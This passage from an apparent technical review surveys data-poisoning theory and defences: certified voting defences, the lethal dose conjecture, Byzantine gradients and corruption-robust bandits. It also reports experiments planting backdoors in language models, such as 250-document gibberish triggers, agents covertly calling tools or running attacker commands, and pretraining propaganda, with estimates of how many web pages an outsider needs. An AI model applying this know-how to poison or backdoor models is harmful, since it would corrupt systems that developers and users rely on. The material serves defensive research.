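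Even with randomness, excess error of order √η is unavoidable for a single seller. When the true share of fakes is 0.5 − √η, a good learner must nearly always answer "genuine", and at 0.5 + √η it must nearly always answer "fake". Otherwise its excess error is already about √η without any attack. At η = 0.001 these shares are 0.468 and 0.532. The adversary can shift the apparent share by 0.001 in either direction, so about 32 steps of 0.002 cover the whole range. The learner's probability of answering "fake" rises from near 0 to near 1 over those steps, so at least one step must raise it by about 3 percentage points. For a source at that point, the adversary pushes the answer towards "genuine" when the true label is "fake" and towards "fake" when it is "genuine". Each case arises about half the time, so the error rises by about half of that increase, or 1.6 points.

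If d sellers have equal shares of the reviews, the adversary can target just one of them, which raises the corruption rate for that seller from η to dη. The resulting excess error is of order √(dη), and Chornomaz and colleagues prove that this bound holds for every class of VC dimension d, up to logarithmic factors. More data does not remove this error, because for any learner there is a single source that forces an error of this order at infinitely many sample sizes.

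For d = 10 and η = 0.001, dη is 1% and √(dη) is 10%. Reducing η by a factor of 100 divides dη by 100 but √(dη) only by 10. The proved constants are again loose. The lower bound is √(dη)/36, about 0.3% here, and the upper bound is 36√(dη)·log(e/(dη)), which exceeds 100%. With d = 10, the upper bound falls below 100% only when the adversary controls fewer than about one example in 2.3 million.

For a finite class of m rules, the learner of Chornomaz and colleagues picks each rule with probability proportional to e^(−t·L), where L is the rule's error on the training data and t = √(log m / η). The idea comes from *differential privacy*, which requires that no single person's data affect an output much. With 1,000 rules and η = 0.001, t is about 83. A rule with one percentage point more error than another is then less than half as likely to be chosen, and the adversary can change any rule's probability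 by at most about 18%. For an infinite class, the learner first uses a small random part of the data to reduce the class to a finite list of representative rules.

### Predictions that come with a guarantee

These rates describe a typical test input, so a user can't use them to decide whether to trust a particular prediction. Balcan and colleagues' *robustly-reliable learner* outputs a label and a corruption rate. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the true rule belongs to the class and the adversary has altered no more than that fraction of the training set.

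For each label, "fake" and "genuine", the learner finds the smallest number of training examples that a rule must contradict to give the test input that label. Suppose that with 1,000 examples these numbers are 20 for "fake" and 70 for "genuine". If the adversary altered at most 69 examples, the true rule contradicts at most 69, while every rule that answers "genuine" contradicts at least 70. The true rule must therefore answer "fake", so the learner's answer of "fake" is guaranteed correct if at most 6.9% of the examples were altered. To find each number, the learner can add many copies of the test input with that label to the training data and run an ordinary search for the best-fitting rule.

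An adversary within the stated limit can't make this learner guarantee a wrong prediction, but it can make the learner lose its guarantee. Balcan and colleagues show that the learner keeps a guarantee at level η for exactly those inputs on which all rules within 2η of the true rule agree. The distance between two rules is the fraction of the clean sample on which they differ. No learner with guarantees of this kind can do better, because if another rule within that distance disagrees with the true rule about the input, the adversary can relabel half of the examples on which the two differ, so that the data fit both equally well.

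How useful the guarantee is therefore depends on the class. For halfspaces through the origin, with inputs spread evenly over a ball in nine dimensions, the learner can still guarantee its predictions on over 80% of inputs when 1% of a large training set is corrupt. In the example with 1,000 sellers, the learner can't guarantee any prediction about a small seller at η = 0.001, because two rules that differ only on one small seller are just 0.0005 apart.

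### Certificates from a vote

With neural networks, we usually can't be sure that the true rule belongs to a known class. Most practical certificates therefore guarantee only *stability*, meaning that the prediction would have been the same without the corruption. A filter that labels everything "genuine" is perfectly stable, so a certificate is useful only alongside evidence of accuracy.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into disjoint parts, trains one network on each and takes a vote among the networks. Each example is assigned to a part based only on its own content. For images, the method adds up the pixel values, divides by the number of parts and uses the remainder to choose the part. Inserting or deleting an example therefore changes only one part and at most one vote.

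Suppose 200 models vote 140 to 60. Each vote that switches sides narrows the gap of 80 by two, so 40 changes could produce a tie. The certificate is 40 insertions or deletions if ties go to the current winner, and 39 otherwise. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts, so the certificate covers 20 or 19 replacements. Hanneke and colleagues assign examples to parts by their position in the list, so a replacement affects only one part. The certificate for the same vote is then 39 replacements, but it doesn't cover insertions that shift the other examples.

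Getting more votes requires splitting the training data into more and smaller parts, and models trained on little data are inaccurate. The table shows this loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. Each certificate is a median, the largest number of changes at which the method still classifies half of the test images correctly and certifies those predictions.

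| Parts | Accuracy, any change allowed | Certified insertions or deletions | Accuracy, label flips only | Certified label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | none | 89.0% | 392 |

Nine changes are 0.018% of the training set. The results are much better when the adversary can change only labels, because every model can then learn features from all 50,000 trusted images and needs labels only from its own part. Handwritten digits are also easier. On the MNIST set of 60,000 digits, Levine and Feizi used 3,000 parts and certified robustness to 509 insertions or deletions, with 93.4% accuracy.

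A later method, bagging, trains models on random, overlapping subsets of the data and gives guarantees that hold with high probability. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example in several models in a fixed pattern and obtains larger certificates. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that these certificates also cover backdoor attacks, provided that the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data.

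The standard certificate assumes that a single corrupted example can change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many label flips it takes to change each model's vote. If every model in the 140-to-60 vote needed three flips to switch, the adversary would need about 120 flips. On CIFAR-10, this method certified up to 26.5% more label flips with 10 parts than the standard certificate did with 1,000. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the paper uses looser bounds for finite ones.

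Splitting lowers accuracy especially sharply when labels are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks that classify linked items, such as papers that cite each other. On the citation dataset Cora-ML, plain splitting into 100 parts reduced clean accuracy to just over 20%, and the paper's method restored it to 70–80% in most cases. But when the adversary could corrupt both labels and links, the method could use only about ten parts and certified almost no predictions, even against one change.

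### The lethal dose conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs m clean examples to get a given input right, no defence with n training examples can tolerate more than on the order of n/m corrupted ones. At that limit, a random batch of m training examples contains about one corrupted example on average. The limit fits the dη rate of Hanneke and colleagues. A class of VC dimension d needs on the order of d examples for moderate accuracy, so the conjectured limit is a corrupted fraction η of about 1/d, where dη approaches 1.

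Wang, Levine and Feizi prove matching bounds for three kinds of task: naming clusters that the learner can already tell apart, memorising unrelated inputs, and separating classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions. If the conjecture holds, voting over parts of size m is optimal up to a constant, and improving a defence means finding a learner that needs less data. They tested this by training on automatically varied copies of the images. At similar accuracy, the certified number of changes roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on a set of German traffic signs.

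The conjecture concerns one chosen input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture can overstate the power of untargeted attacks, because one set of corrupted examples may not be able to spoil the predictions for many inputs at once. The example of the 1,000 sellers shows the same difference between spoiling one prediction and spoiling many.

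Noisy labels seem to be a more basic problem for the conjecture. Suppose 51% of one seller's reviews are fake and the learner must name the more common label. About 4,100 clean reviews are enough to name it correctly 90% of the time, so with a million reviews, the lethal dose under the conjecture is on the order of 240. Yet a learner that takes the majority of all million labels withstands nearly 10,000 flips, and the ratio between the two figures grows without limit as the true split approaches 50–50 and the dataset grows. The proof for Gaussian classes doesn't rule this out, because it gives only a lower bound on the number of clean examples needed. Voting over parts is also far from optimal here. With 243 parts of about 4,100 reviews each, about 219 models would vote correctly and 24 incorrectly, which certifies only about 97 flips.

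## Do poisoning attacks on real models fit the noise models?

Learning theorists bound the damage that any attack within a budget can do. Researchers in adversarial machine learning usually start from one training procedure and look for poison that defeats it. They describe this search as a two-level problem. Let S be the clean training set, P the poison, and k the largest number of examples the attacker can add. Write ℓ(θ, z) for the training loss of a model with parameters θ on an example z, and A(θ) for the attacker's own loss, which is low when the model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker's problem is to

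minimise A(θ_P) over every P with at most k examples,

where θ_P minimises Σ ℓ(θ, z) over all z in S and P

The learner trains on everything it receives as if it were all clean (the inner level), and the attacker chooses the poison by anticipating that training (the outer level).

Early attacks solved this problem approximately for small models. A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest possible margin, and its training has a single best solution. In 2012 Battista Biggio and colleagues worked out how this solution shifts when a poisoned example changes, and used this to make the example more damaging step by step. In 2017 Luis Muñoz-González and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks by tracing part of the training backwards.

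Exact solutions are infeasible for deep networks. Testing one candidate P takes a full training run. Applying the calculation for support vector machines to a network would require a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, or 10¹⁸ entries for a billion parameters. Training can also end at any of many good parameter settings, depending on the random starting point and the order of the data, so P alone doesn't determine θ_P. Experimenters therefore find their poison by approximation or trial and error. A successful attack gives them a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do, but they learn much less from a failed one because better poison might have succeeded.

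### What the attacker wants and knows

The choice of A determines the type of attack. For general damage, A falls as the model's error on clean inputs rises, which is the harm covered by the malicious and nasty noise models. For a targeted error, A is the loss on one chosen input, computed with the label the attacker prefers. For a backdoor, A measures how often inputs with the trigger fail to produce the planted behaviour. It usually also includes the error on clean inputs, so that the model still passes ordinary tests.

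Some attacks fall between the last two types. *PoisonForge* (2026) poisoned ten examples, 1% of the training set, to change a model's answers on a single task. The examples were used in *fine-tuning*, which is the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across 12 models, and in the best configuration its success rate exceeded 70% for 11 of them. The planted behaviour appeared on other tasks only 0.47% of the time, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point.

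Attackers also differ in how much of the data they control. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an outsider has to keep the corruption rate low to avoid alerting the model's builder, and that most research assumes 5% or less. A malicious builder could poison the entire training set, and bounds in terms of η are useless at η = 1. Some attackers don't touch the training data, so the noise models don't cover them. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists ways to plant dormant instructions in a deployed system's memory or plug-ins.

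Huber contamination is the noise model closest to an attack by an outsider who posts text on the web before a developer collects it. This attacker can add examples but can't delete any, and never sees the finished dataset.

### 250 documents at every size

Until recently, most studies of poisoned language models fixed the corruption rate, often at 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so at a fixed rate an attacker would need more poison for larger models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight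 set-ups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured success by the rise in *perplexity*, which is high when text is improbable, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

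Two further experiments by Souly and colleagues showed the same pattern. In the first, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the corruption rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the second, they used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

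These results cover a few simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest current models. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from the first, long phase of training (*pretraining*) survive the later phases that turn a model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The attack's failure at 100 documents applies only to the poison tested, so it doesn't establish a safe number of poisoned documents.

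### Why this doesn't contradict the floors

The floors for malicious and nasty noise are proportional or nearly proportional to η, and they apply to average error on clean inputs. At η = 0.00016%, the nasty-noise floor of 2η is about three errors per million predictions. A backdoor doesn't have to push average error above that floor, because clean inputs almost never contain the trigger. If a fraction τ of them do, even a backdoor that always works raises average error by at most τ. A learner can therefore meet its guarantee on average error and still have a backdoor that always works.

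Huber contamination also explains why clean data fails to dilute the poison. Let p(x) be the density of clean inputs at x and q(x) that of poisoned inputs, all of which carry the attacker's label. Let c(x) be the share of clean examples at x that carry this label too. In the mixture that the learner sees, the share of examples at x with the attacker's label is

[(1 − η)·p(x)·c(x) + η·q(x)] / [(1 − η)·p(x) + η·q(x)]

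This equals 1 wherever p(x) is zero and q(x) is not, however small η is. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) uses a similar mixture argument to explain why poison dominates where clean data are sparse.

With a finite training set, the learner must also see enough poison to pick up the association at all. Call this number k₀. It depends on the learner and on the behaviour, but there is no obvious reason for it to grow with the number of clean examples, n. If the trigger does occur in clean data, the poison must also outnumber the roughly τn clean examples that contain it. As a rough guide, then, the attacker needs

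max(k₀, τn) poisoned examples

Suppose k₀ is 250 for a review filter and the trigger is a phrase found in one clean review in 10,000. Among 100,000 reviews, only ten clean ones contain the phrase, so 250 poisoned reviews are enough. Among 100 million, 10,000 clean ones contain it, and the attacker needs about 10,000 poisoned ones. The number needed stays fixed up to about 2.5 million reviews, then grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. If clean reviews never contain the phrase, 250 poisoned reviews are enough at any size.

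The poisoning budget should therefore be measured as a fraction of the dataset when the attack aims at general damage, because the poison competes with all the other data. A fraction also suits a targeted error on an ordinary input, but it should be the poisoned fraction of the examples that bear on that input. For a backdoor whose trigger is absent from clean data, the budget should be the number of poisoned examples.

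The theory of instance-targeted poisoning doesn't cover such a backdoor, because the theory assumes that the test input comes from the clean source. In the earlier example of 1,000 sellers, the attacker had to relabel about 50 reviews to control the prediction for a small seller. A trigger resembles a seller with no reviews, because the clean data has no examples of it. Chornomaz and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody that every PAC learnable class remains learnable under targeted poisoning if the corruption rate falls to zero as the sample grows. The rate does fall to zero if the number of poisoned documents stays at 250, so with enough data a suitable learner can protect inputs from the clean source, but the theorem doesn't cover inputs with a trigger.

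The constant count was also found with ordinary training, and other learning methods may resist poisoning better. Under the voting defence described earlier, for example, 250 added documents could change at most 250 of 1,000 votes.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, exactly solve a small model in which a single artificial neuron separates two Gaussian clusters. An attacker shifts a fraction η of the points in one cluster by a trigger of strength α and relabels those points. Clean accuracy changes only in proportion to η², so it gives almost no warning. If the neuron is linear, success depends on ηα², and an attacker who poisons a hundredth as much data needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can adapt its internal features to the data, as deep networks do, success depends on ηα⁴, and the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong.

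Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant counts, but it only partly explains them. At a fixed trigger strength, their attacker still needs to poison a fixed fraction of the training data. To keep the number of poisoned examples constant while the clean data grow twentyfold, the attacker would have to make the trigger about twice as strong. But Souly and colleagues used the same kind of trigger throughout.

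### Later evidence on counts and fractions

*SilentCall* (2026) tested the question directly in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, planting a backdoor that made an agent call a tool covertly. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples and showed no steady relation to their share of the data. But the number of clean examples varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the work of Souly and colleagues, so this is weaker evidence that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned examples. The poisoned share still affected concealment, because the planted behaviour began to appear without the trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

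The clearest counter-evidence comes from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which used fine-tuning to give models a general liking for a chosen subject, without a trigger. In this attack, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This fits the rough guide above, because the poisoned examples were answers to everyday prompts and had to compete with clean answers to similar prompts.

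A trigger is only part of the explanation. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text with a little poison that favoured one of two rival companies. They then measured how often each model preferred the favoured company. When poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, this preference rose by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and by 11.2 in the largest, which was trained on 20 times as much text and so 20 times as much poison.

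The results fit the number of poisoned tokens much better than their share. About 260,000 poisoned tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 points, and about 280,000 moved a model with 709 million parameters by 11.1, although the share was ten times lower. Across all the sizes and shares, the effect rises fairly steadily with the number of poisoned tokens and levels off at about 20 points. Perhaps the clean text seldom compared the two companies, so there was little to counteract the poison. Larger models may also learn more from each example, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

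The evidence here on medical misinformation is second-hand. The review *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* reports that Alber and colleagues (2025) made a model more likely to produce medically harmful text by placing misinformation in 0.001% of its training tokens. A result at only one fraction can't show whether the count or the fraction of poisoned tokens mattered.

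Poison in pretraining data also has to survive later training. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, clean instruction tuning cut the effect in the largest model to between 2.3 and 3.3 points, and larger models kept less of it than smaller ones. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a backdoor that makes an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, then trained the models on clean data in three phases. When the trigger was text that can occur naturally in a user's request, the model with 600 million parameters ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 13.1% of test prompts, and the model with 4 billion did so on 92.7%. Without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples.

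That attack used about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with a rarer trigger, running each setting once. The success rate was 20.0% at 0.1% and 1.4% with 2,500 documents. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that reliably produced gibberish. The necessary count k₀ therefore seems to depend heavily on the behaviour and on how much clean training follows, and 250 is not a general threshold. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so their results can't show whether the count or the fraction matters more.

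An outsider would have to post far more than 250 documents to plant even a simple backdoor. Graf and colleagues estimate that text added through public comments has about a 0.13% chance per web page of reaching a training set, because most pages don't accept comments and filters remove much of the rest. At that rate, an outsider would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. The estimate is based on one open data pipeline, and other developers' filters may differ.

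### Poisoned data and corrupted gradients

Some developers train a model without collecting the data in one place. A server sends the current model to many users, and each user returns a *gradient*, which describes how the loss on that user's data changes with the model's parameters. The server combines the gradients and updates the model. Researchers call a user *Byzantine* if it may send anything. Such a user seems stronger than one who can only falsify data, and is certainly no weaker, since it can train on poisoned data and report the result, as *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) notes.

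Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved a converse. In their setting, each user n has a personal model θₙ, and the system keeps it close to a shared model ρ. In the simplest version, the system minimises

Σₙ [Lₙ(θₙ) + λ‖ρ − θₙ‖²]

where Lₙ is the loss on user n's data and λ sets the strength of the pull between the models. An honest user reports the gradient 2λ(ρ − θₙ). The proof turns false gradients into false data in three steps:

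1. Suppose the attacker's gradients settle down to a fixed g and bring the shared model to the attacker's target t.
2. A user whose personal model was t − g/(2λ) would honestly report the same g once the shared model had reached t.
3. The attacker labels many inputs with that personal model. The system learns the model from these labels, and the attacker's honestly computed gradients then hold the shared model as close to t as desired.

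The proof requires convex losses, for which every local minimum is a global minimum, and a system that recovers any user's preferred model from enough data. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that linear and logistic regression meet the second condition. The result doesn't cover false gradients that never converge.

Limits proved for Byzantine users therefore carry over to poisoned data. If half or more of the users are attackers, no algorithm can guarantee a shared model close to the average of the honest users' preferred models. If a smaller fraction η are attackers, no algorithm can guarantee a distance from that average below η/(1 − η) times the largest disagreement between honest users. The same expression gives the malicious-noise floor for fixed rules, but here η is a fraction of users, and each attacker may supply any amount of data.

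The penalty in the formula also matters a great deal. In an experiment with handwritten digits, ten honest users held 6,000 images each, and one attacker wanted the shared model to read every digit as the next one up. About 2,000 fabricated examples, 3% of the total, were enough for an effective attack. The honest users agreed with one another, so the limit above doesn't make this damage unavoidable. The attack worked because the penalty used the squared distance, which lets a single user pull on the shared model without limit. Using the unsquared distance instead caps each user's pull at λ, and the attacker's false gradients then failed.

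Deep networks don't satisfy the theorem's conditions, because different parameter values can give the same network. The argument still applies to a network's last layer if the other layers stay fixed, but the attacker must be able to create inputs that produce any internal representation it chooses.

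## Can a learner that picks its own actions tolerate corrupted rewards?

A corrupted reward puts a false record in a bandit learner's data, and it can also stop the learner from collecting the records that would correct the mistake. Lykouris and colleagues studied this problem with a weak adversary, which fixes its corruption before the learner draws an action. The learner doesn't know the corruption budget C, but it should lose little when C is small.

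### How 130 hidden clicks defeat elimination

In the earlier example of a news site with a million visits, 60% of visitors click on article A and 50% on article B. A standard algorithm, *active arm elimination*, shows the articles in turn and tracks each one's average click rate. After showing an article n times, it allows a margin of error of √(ln T / n), where T is the number of visits and ln T is about 13.8. It permanently drops an article whose average trails the other's by more than the sum of their margins. On clean data, it drops B when 2√(13.8/n) falls below 0.1. This takes about 5,500 showings of each article and loses about 550 clicks compared with always showing A.

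Now suppose that someone hides every click on A from the start. A's recorded rate is 0 and B's is about 0.5, so the margins only have to shrink to 0.25 each before the algorithm drops A. That takes about 220 showings of each article, or 440 visits, during which the attacker hides about 130 clicks. The attacker can stop there, because the algorithm never shows A again. The algorithm then loses a tenth of a click per visit for the rest of the run, almost 100,000 clicks in all. Because it shows the articles in a fixed order, even a weak adversary knows which one comes next and wastes none of its budget.

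If the learner knows C, it can protect itself by widening the margins. Corruption of total size C can shift an average of n records by at most C/n, so the learner adds C/n to each margin. With C = 130, the site under attack keeps A and drops B after about 12,000 showings of each article, losing about 1,200 clicks. In general, the learner needs on the order of C/Δ extra showings and loses Δ clicks on average in each, so its extra loss is on the order of C. But the site loses most of these clicks even when nobody attacks (about 1,000 in total, compared with 550 without the wider margins), and an attacker who can corrupt more than the learner expected can still get A dropped.

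### A race between fast and slow layers

Lykouris and colleagues avoid having to know C by running about log₂ T copies of the elimination algorithm side by side, or 20 for a million visits. On each visit, the learner picks one copy, or *layer*, at random and uses it to choose the article. It picks each layer ℓ above 1 with probability 2^(−ℓ), and layer 1 with the remaining probability. Each layer learns only from its own visits, so the early layers learn faster than the later ones.

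Rare sampling protects the slow layers because the adversary must choose its corruption before the learner picks a layer. If the adversary hides 130 clicks, an average of about half a hidden click reaches layer 8, which runs on one visit in 256. Timing the corruption based on everything that has happened so far hardly helps the adversary. With probability 1 − δ, a layer that runs with probability at most 1/C receives no more than ln(1/δ) + 3 units of corruption. At 99% confidence, that is 7.6 units, which the layer can tolerate with slightly wider margins.

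The slow layers also correct the fast ones, because when a layer drops an article, all faster layers drop it too. If the attack has made layer 1 drop A, layer 1 shows B until a slower, more reliable layer drops B. The learner then shows an article that a slower layer has not dropped.

The correction can take a long time. A layer that runs on one visit in C needs about C times as many visits to finish as ordinary elimination does, and meanwhile the faster layers may be showing the wrong article. C therefore multiplies the clean cost, and the regret is on the order of

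Σₐ [K·C·log(KT/δ) + log T] · log(KT/δ) / Δ(a)

The factor K appears because the slow layer divides its visits among up to K articles, while a faster layer may spend all of its visits on one bad article. This guarantee is vacuous for the news site. Even with the narrower margins used above, layer 8 would need about 11,000 visits of its own to drop B, which would take 2.8 million visits to the site.

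### BARBAR: never drop an action

Gupta and colleagues replaced the multiplication with an addition. Their algorithm, BARBAR (for "Bad Arms get Recourse"), divides the run into epochs that grow roughly fourfold each time. It keeps an estimate g of each action's gap, starting at 1, and uses a constant λ = 1024·ln(8K·log₂T/δ). In epoch m, it works as follows:

1. Plan λ/g² showings for each article. These numbers add up to the length of the epoch.
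2. On each visit, draw an article at random, with probabilities proportional to the planned numbers.
3. At the end of the epoch, estimate each article's click rate from that epoch's records alone.
4. Subtract g/16 from each estimated rate and take the highest result as a benchmark.
5. Set each article's new gap estimate to the benchmark minus its estimated rate, or to 2^(−m) if that is larger.

Gap estimates can exceed 1 only by about as much as random error and corruption allow, so even an article that looks bad is still shown many times in every epoch. An attacker who ruins the estimates in one epoch must corrupt rewards again to ruin them in the next.

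The regret bound follows from a limit on how far corruption in one epoch can shift an article's estimated rate. Suppose an epoch has N visits and the adversary uses c units of corruption in it. An article with n planned showings appears with probability n/N on each visit, so on average at most c·n/N units reach its records. Dividing by n gives a shift of at most c/N in its estimated rate, however rarely it appears. (The proof allows 2c/N, plus random error.) This step requires a weak adversary, one that doesn't see the draw before choosing its corruption. An adversary that saw the draw could corrupt only the visits that show a rare action, which multiplies the effect of each unit by the inverse of that action's probability, as Di and Gu (2026) point out in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*.

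To hide a gap of Δ, the adversary must therefore spend on the order of ΔN. The next epoch plans at most 4N showings of any one article, so a bad article with that gap costs at most about 4ΔN clicks, which is again on the order of c. But by making the best article look worse, the adversary can make all the bad ones look good at once, so the total is on the order of K·c. Older corruption fades quickly, because earlier gap estimates enter only through the small g/16 correction. Adding up the epochs gives a regret on the order of

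K·C + Σₐ log T · log(K·log T/δ) / Δ(a)

with probability 1 − δ. Gupta and colleagues also show that BARBAR really can lose K·C. Suppose there are ten articles, one that every visitor clicks on and nine that nobody does. If the adversary hides all clicks for one long epoch, the ten articles look equally bad, and the next epoch shows each of them on the order of C times.

BARBAR's constants are very large. For the news site with δ = 1%, λ is about 10,600, and the first three epochs take 446,000 visits. They show A and B equally often, because the minimum gap estimates of 1/2 and 1/4 are above the true gap of 0.1. The fourth epoch would do the same for another 1.36 million visits. BARBAR would therefore show B on half of the million visits and lose 50,000 clicks, as many as choosing at random would, whether or not anyone attacked. Hiding 130 clicks would shift its estimates by at most about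 0.013, so it is robust, but a million visits is too few for it to use what it learns. A smaller λ would work faster, but the proof wouldn't cover it.

### Why some loss in proportion to C is unavoidable

Measured on clean rewards, every learner must sometimes lose on the order of C, even if it knows C. The earlier example of swapped clicks showed this for a whole run, and the argument also works with a smaller budget. Hiding one in six of A's clicks makes the two articles look equally good and uses 0.1 units per visit on average, so a budget of C lasts for about 10C visits. During that time the learner can't tell whether A or B is better, so in one of the two cases it loses at least 0.05 clicks per visit, or C/2 in total. Gupta and colleagues and Lykouris and colleagues give similar arguments for actions with a gap of 1.

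If the learner is scored on corrupted rewards, this argument fails, because the two articles do give the same reward while the attack lasts. Some algorithms can then keep regret near √(KT) however large C is. Lykouris and colleagues proved that learners with logarithmic regret on clean data still face a loss linear in C. Such a learner tries an inferior action only about (log T)/Δ² times in the whole run. If the run is divided into intervals, each three times as long as the one before, there are on the order of log T intervals. In at least one of them, say from round C to round 3C, the learner therefore tries the inferior action only a few times on average.

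The adversary makes the better action look inferior until round C and then stops. Until then, the learner sees exactly what it would see if the action were inferior, so it hardly tries the action again before round 3C and is unlikely to notice the change. It loses about 2CΔ between rounds C and 3C. Under the corrupted score, it had gained about CΔ earlier by choosing the action that then had the higher reward, which leaves a loss on the order of CΔ. The theorem treats Δ as a constant and shows that this happens with at least a fixed probability for some C in any range from T^ε to T^ε′, where ε and ε′ are constants with 0 < ε < ε′ < 1. It doesn't cover every value of C.

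### Learners that suit both random and adversarial rewards

Another line of work started from *adversarial bandits*, where rewards need not follow fixed averages and an adversary may set every one. The lowest regret a learner can guarantee in that setting is on the order of √(KT), about 1,400 for the news site. In 2012 Sébastien Bubeck and Aleksandrs Slivkins asked whether one algorithm could match this and also achieve logarithmic regret when rewards are random, without knowing which case it faced. Such an algorithm is called *best-of-both-worlds*. Early versions began by assuming random rewards and switched permanently to an adversarial method if the data looked suspicious, so they could treat a slightly corrupted run as a fully adversarial one.

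Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, achieved both rates, up to constants, with a single rule that never switches. The rule works with losses, here 1 for a visit without a click and 0 for a click. When the site shows an article that had probability w, the algorithm adds the recorded loss divided by w to that article's running total. Dividing by w makes up for the visits on which the article didn't appear, so the total is correct on average. In its simplest version, the algorithm shows article i on visit t with probability

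wₜ(i) = t / (L(i) − x)²

where L(i) is the article's running total and x is a number chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. On clean data, B's total pulls ahead of A's by about 0.1 per visit, so B's probability is about 100/t. That is 1% on the 10,000th visit and 0.01% on the millionth. Added up over the run, this gives on the order of (log T)/Δ² showings of B, the same as for standard algorithms, but the learner never stops checking.

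The same analysis handles corruption. Write w for the average probability of showing B on visit t. Whatever the rewards are, the regret on corrupted rewards is at most about c·Σₜ √(w/t) for some constant c. It is also at least Σₜ Δ·w − 2C, because each showing of B costs Δ in clean rewards and corruption can change the total by at most 2C. Doubling the upper bound and subtracting the lower bound gives

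Regret ≤ Σₜ [2c·√(w/t) − Δ·w] + 2C

The bracket is at most c²/(Δ·t) for any w, and summing this bound over t gives about c²·(log T)/Δ. The regret on corrupted rewards is therefore on the order of (log T)/Δ + C, and measuring regret on clean rewards instead adds at most another 2C.

The constants in Zimmert and Seldin's theorem are small enough to make it useful. For the news site, it guarantees an average loss of at most about 750 clicks if nobody interferes, and about 1,270 against any weak adversary who hides 130 clicks. Ordinary elimination loses almost 100,000 under the attack described earlier. Zimmert and Seldin also ran experiments in which the actions' average rewards changed over time but the gaps between them stayed fixed. UCB1 and Thompson sampling, two of the most widely used bandit algorithms, had almost linear regret in some of these, while Tsallis-INF's regret stayed logarithmic.

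The proof assumes that only one action is best before corruption, though Zimmert and Seldin's experiments suggest that the algorithm doesn't need this. A more important limitation is that the guarantee concerns average regret, so occasional runs can have much larger losses. If U is the regret without corruption, Tsallis-INF's average regret on corrupted rewards is on the order of U + √(UC). This grows more slowly than C, which seems to conflict with the lower bound of Lykouris and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the lower bound concerns the loss in individual runs, while an average lets gains in some runs offset losses in others.

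*Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) tightened the bound so that it rises smoothly to the adversarial rate of √(KT) as C grows. For the news site, the bound reaches that rate at about C = 100,000. An attacker would need the same budget to erase the gap completely by hiding a sixth of A's clicks for the whole run.

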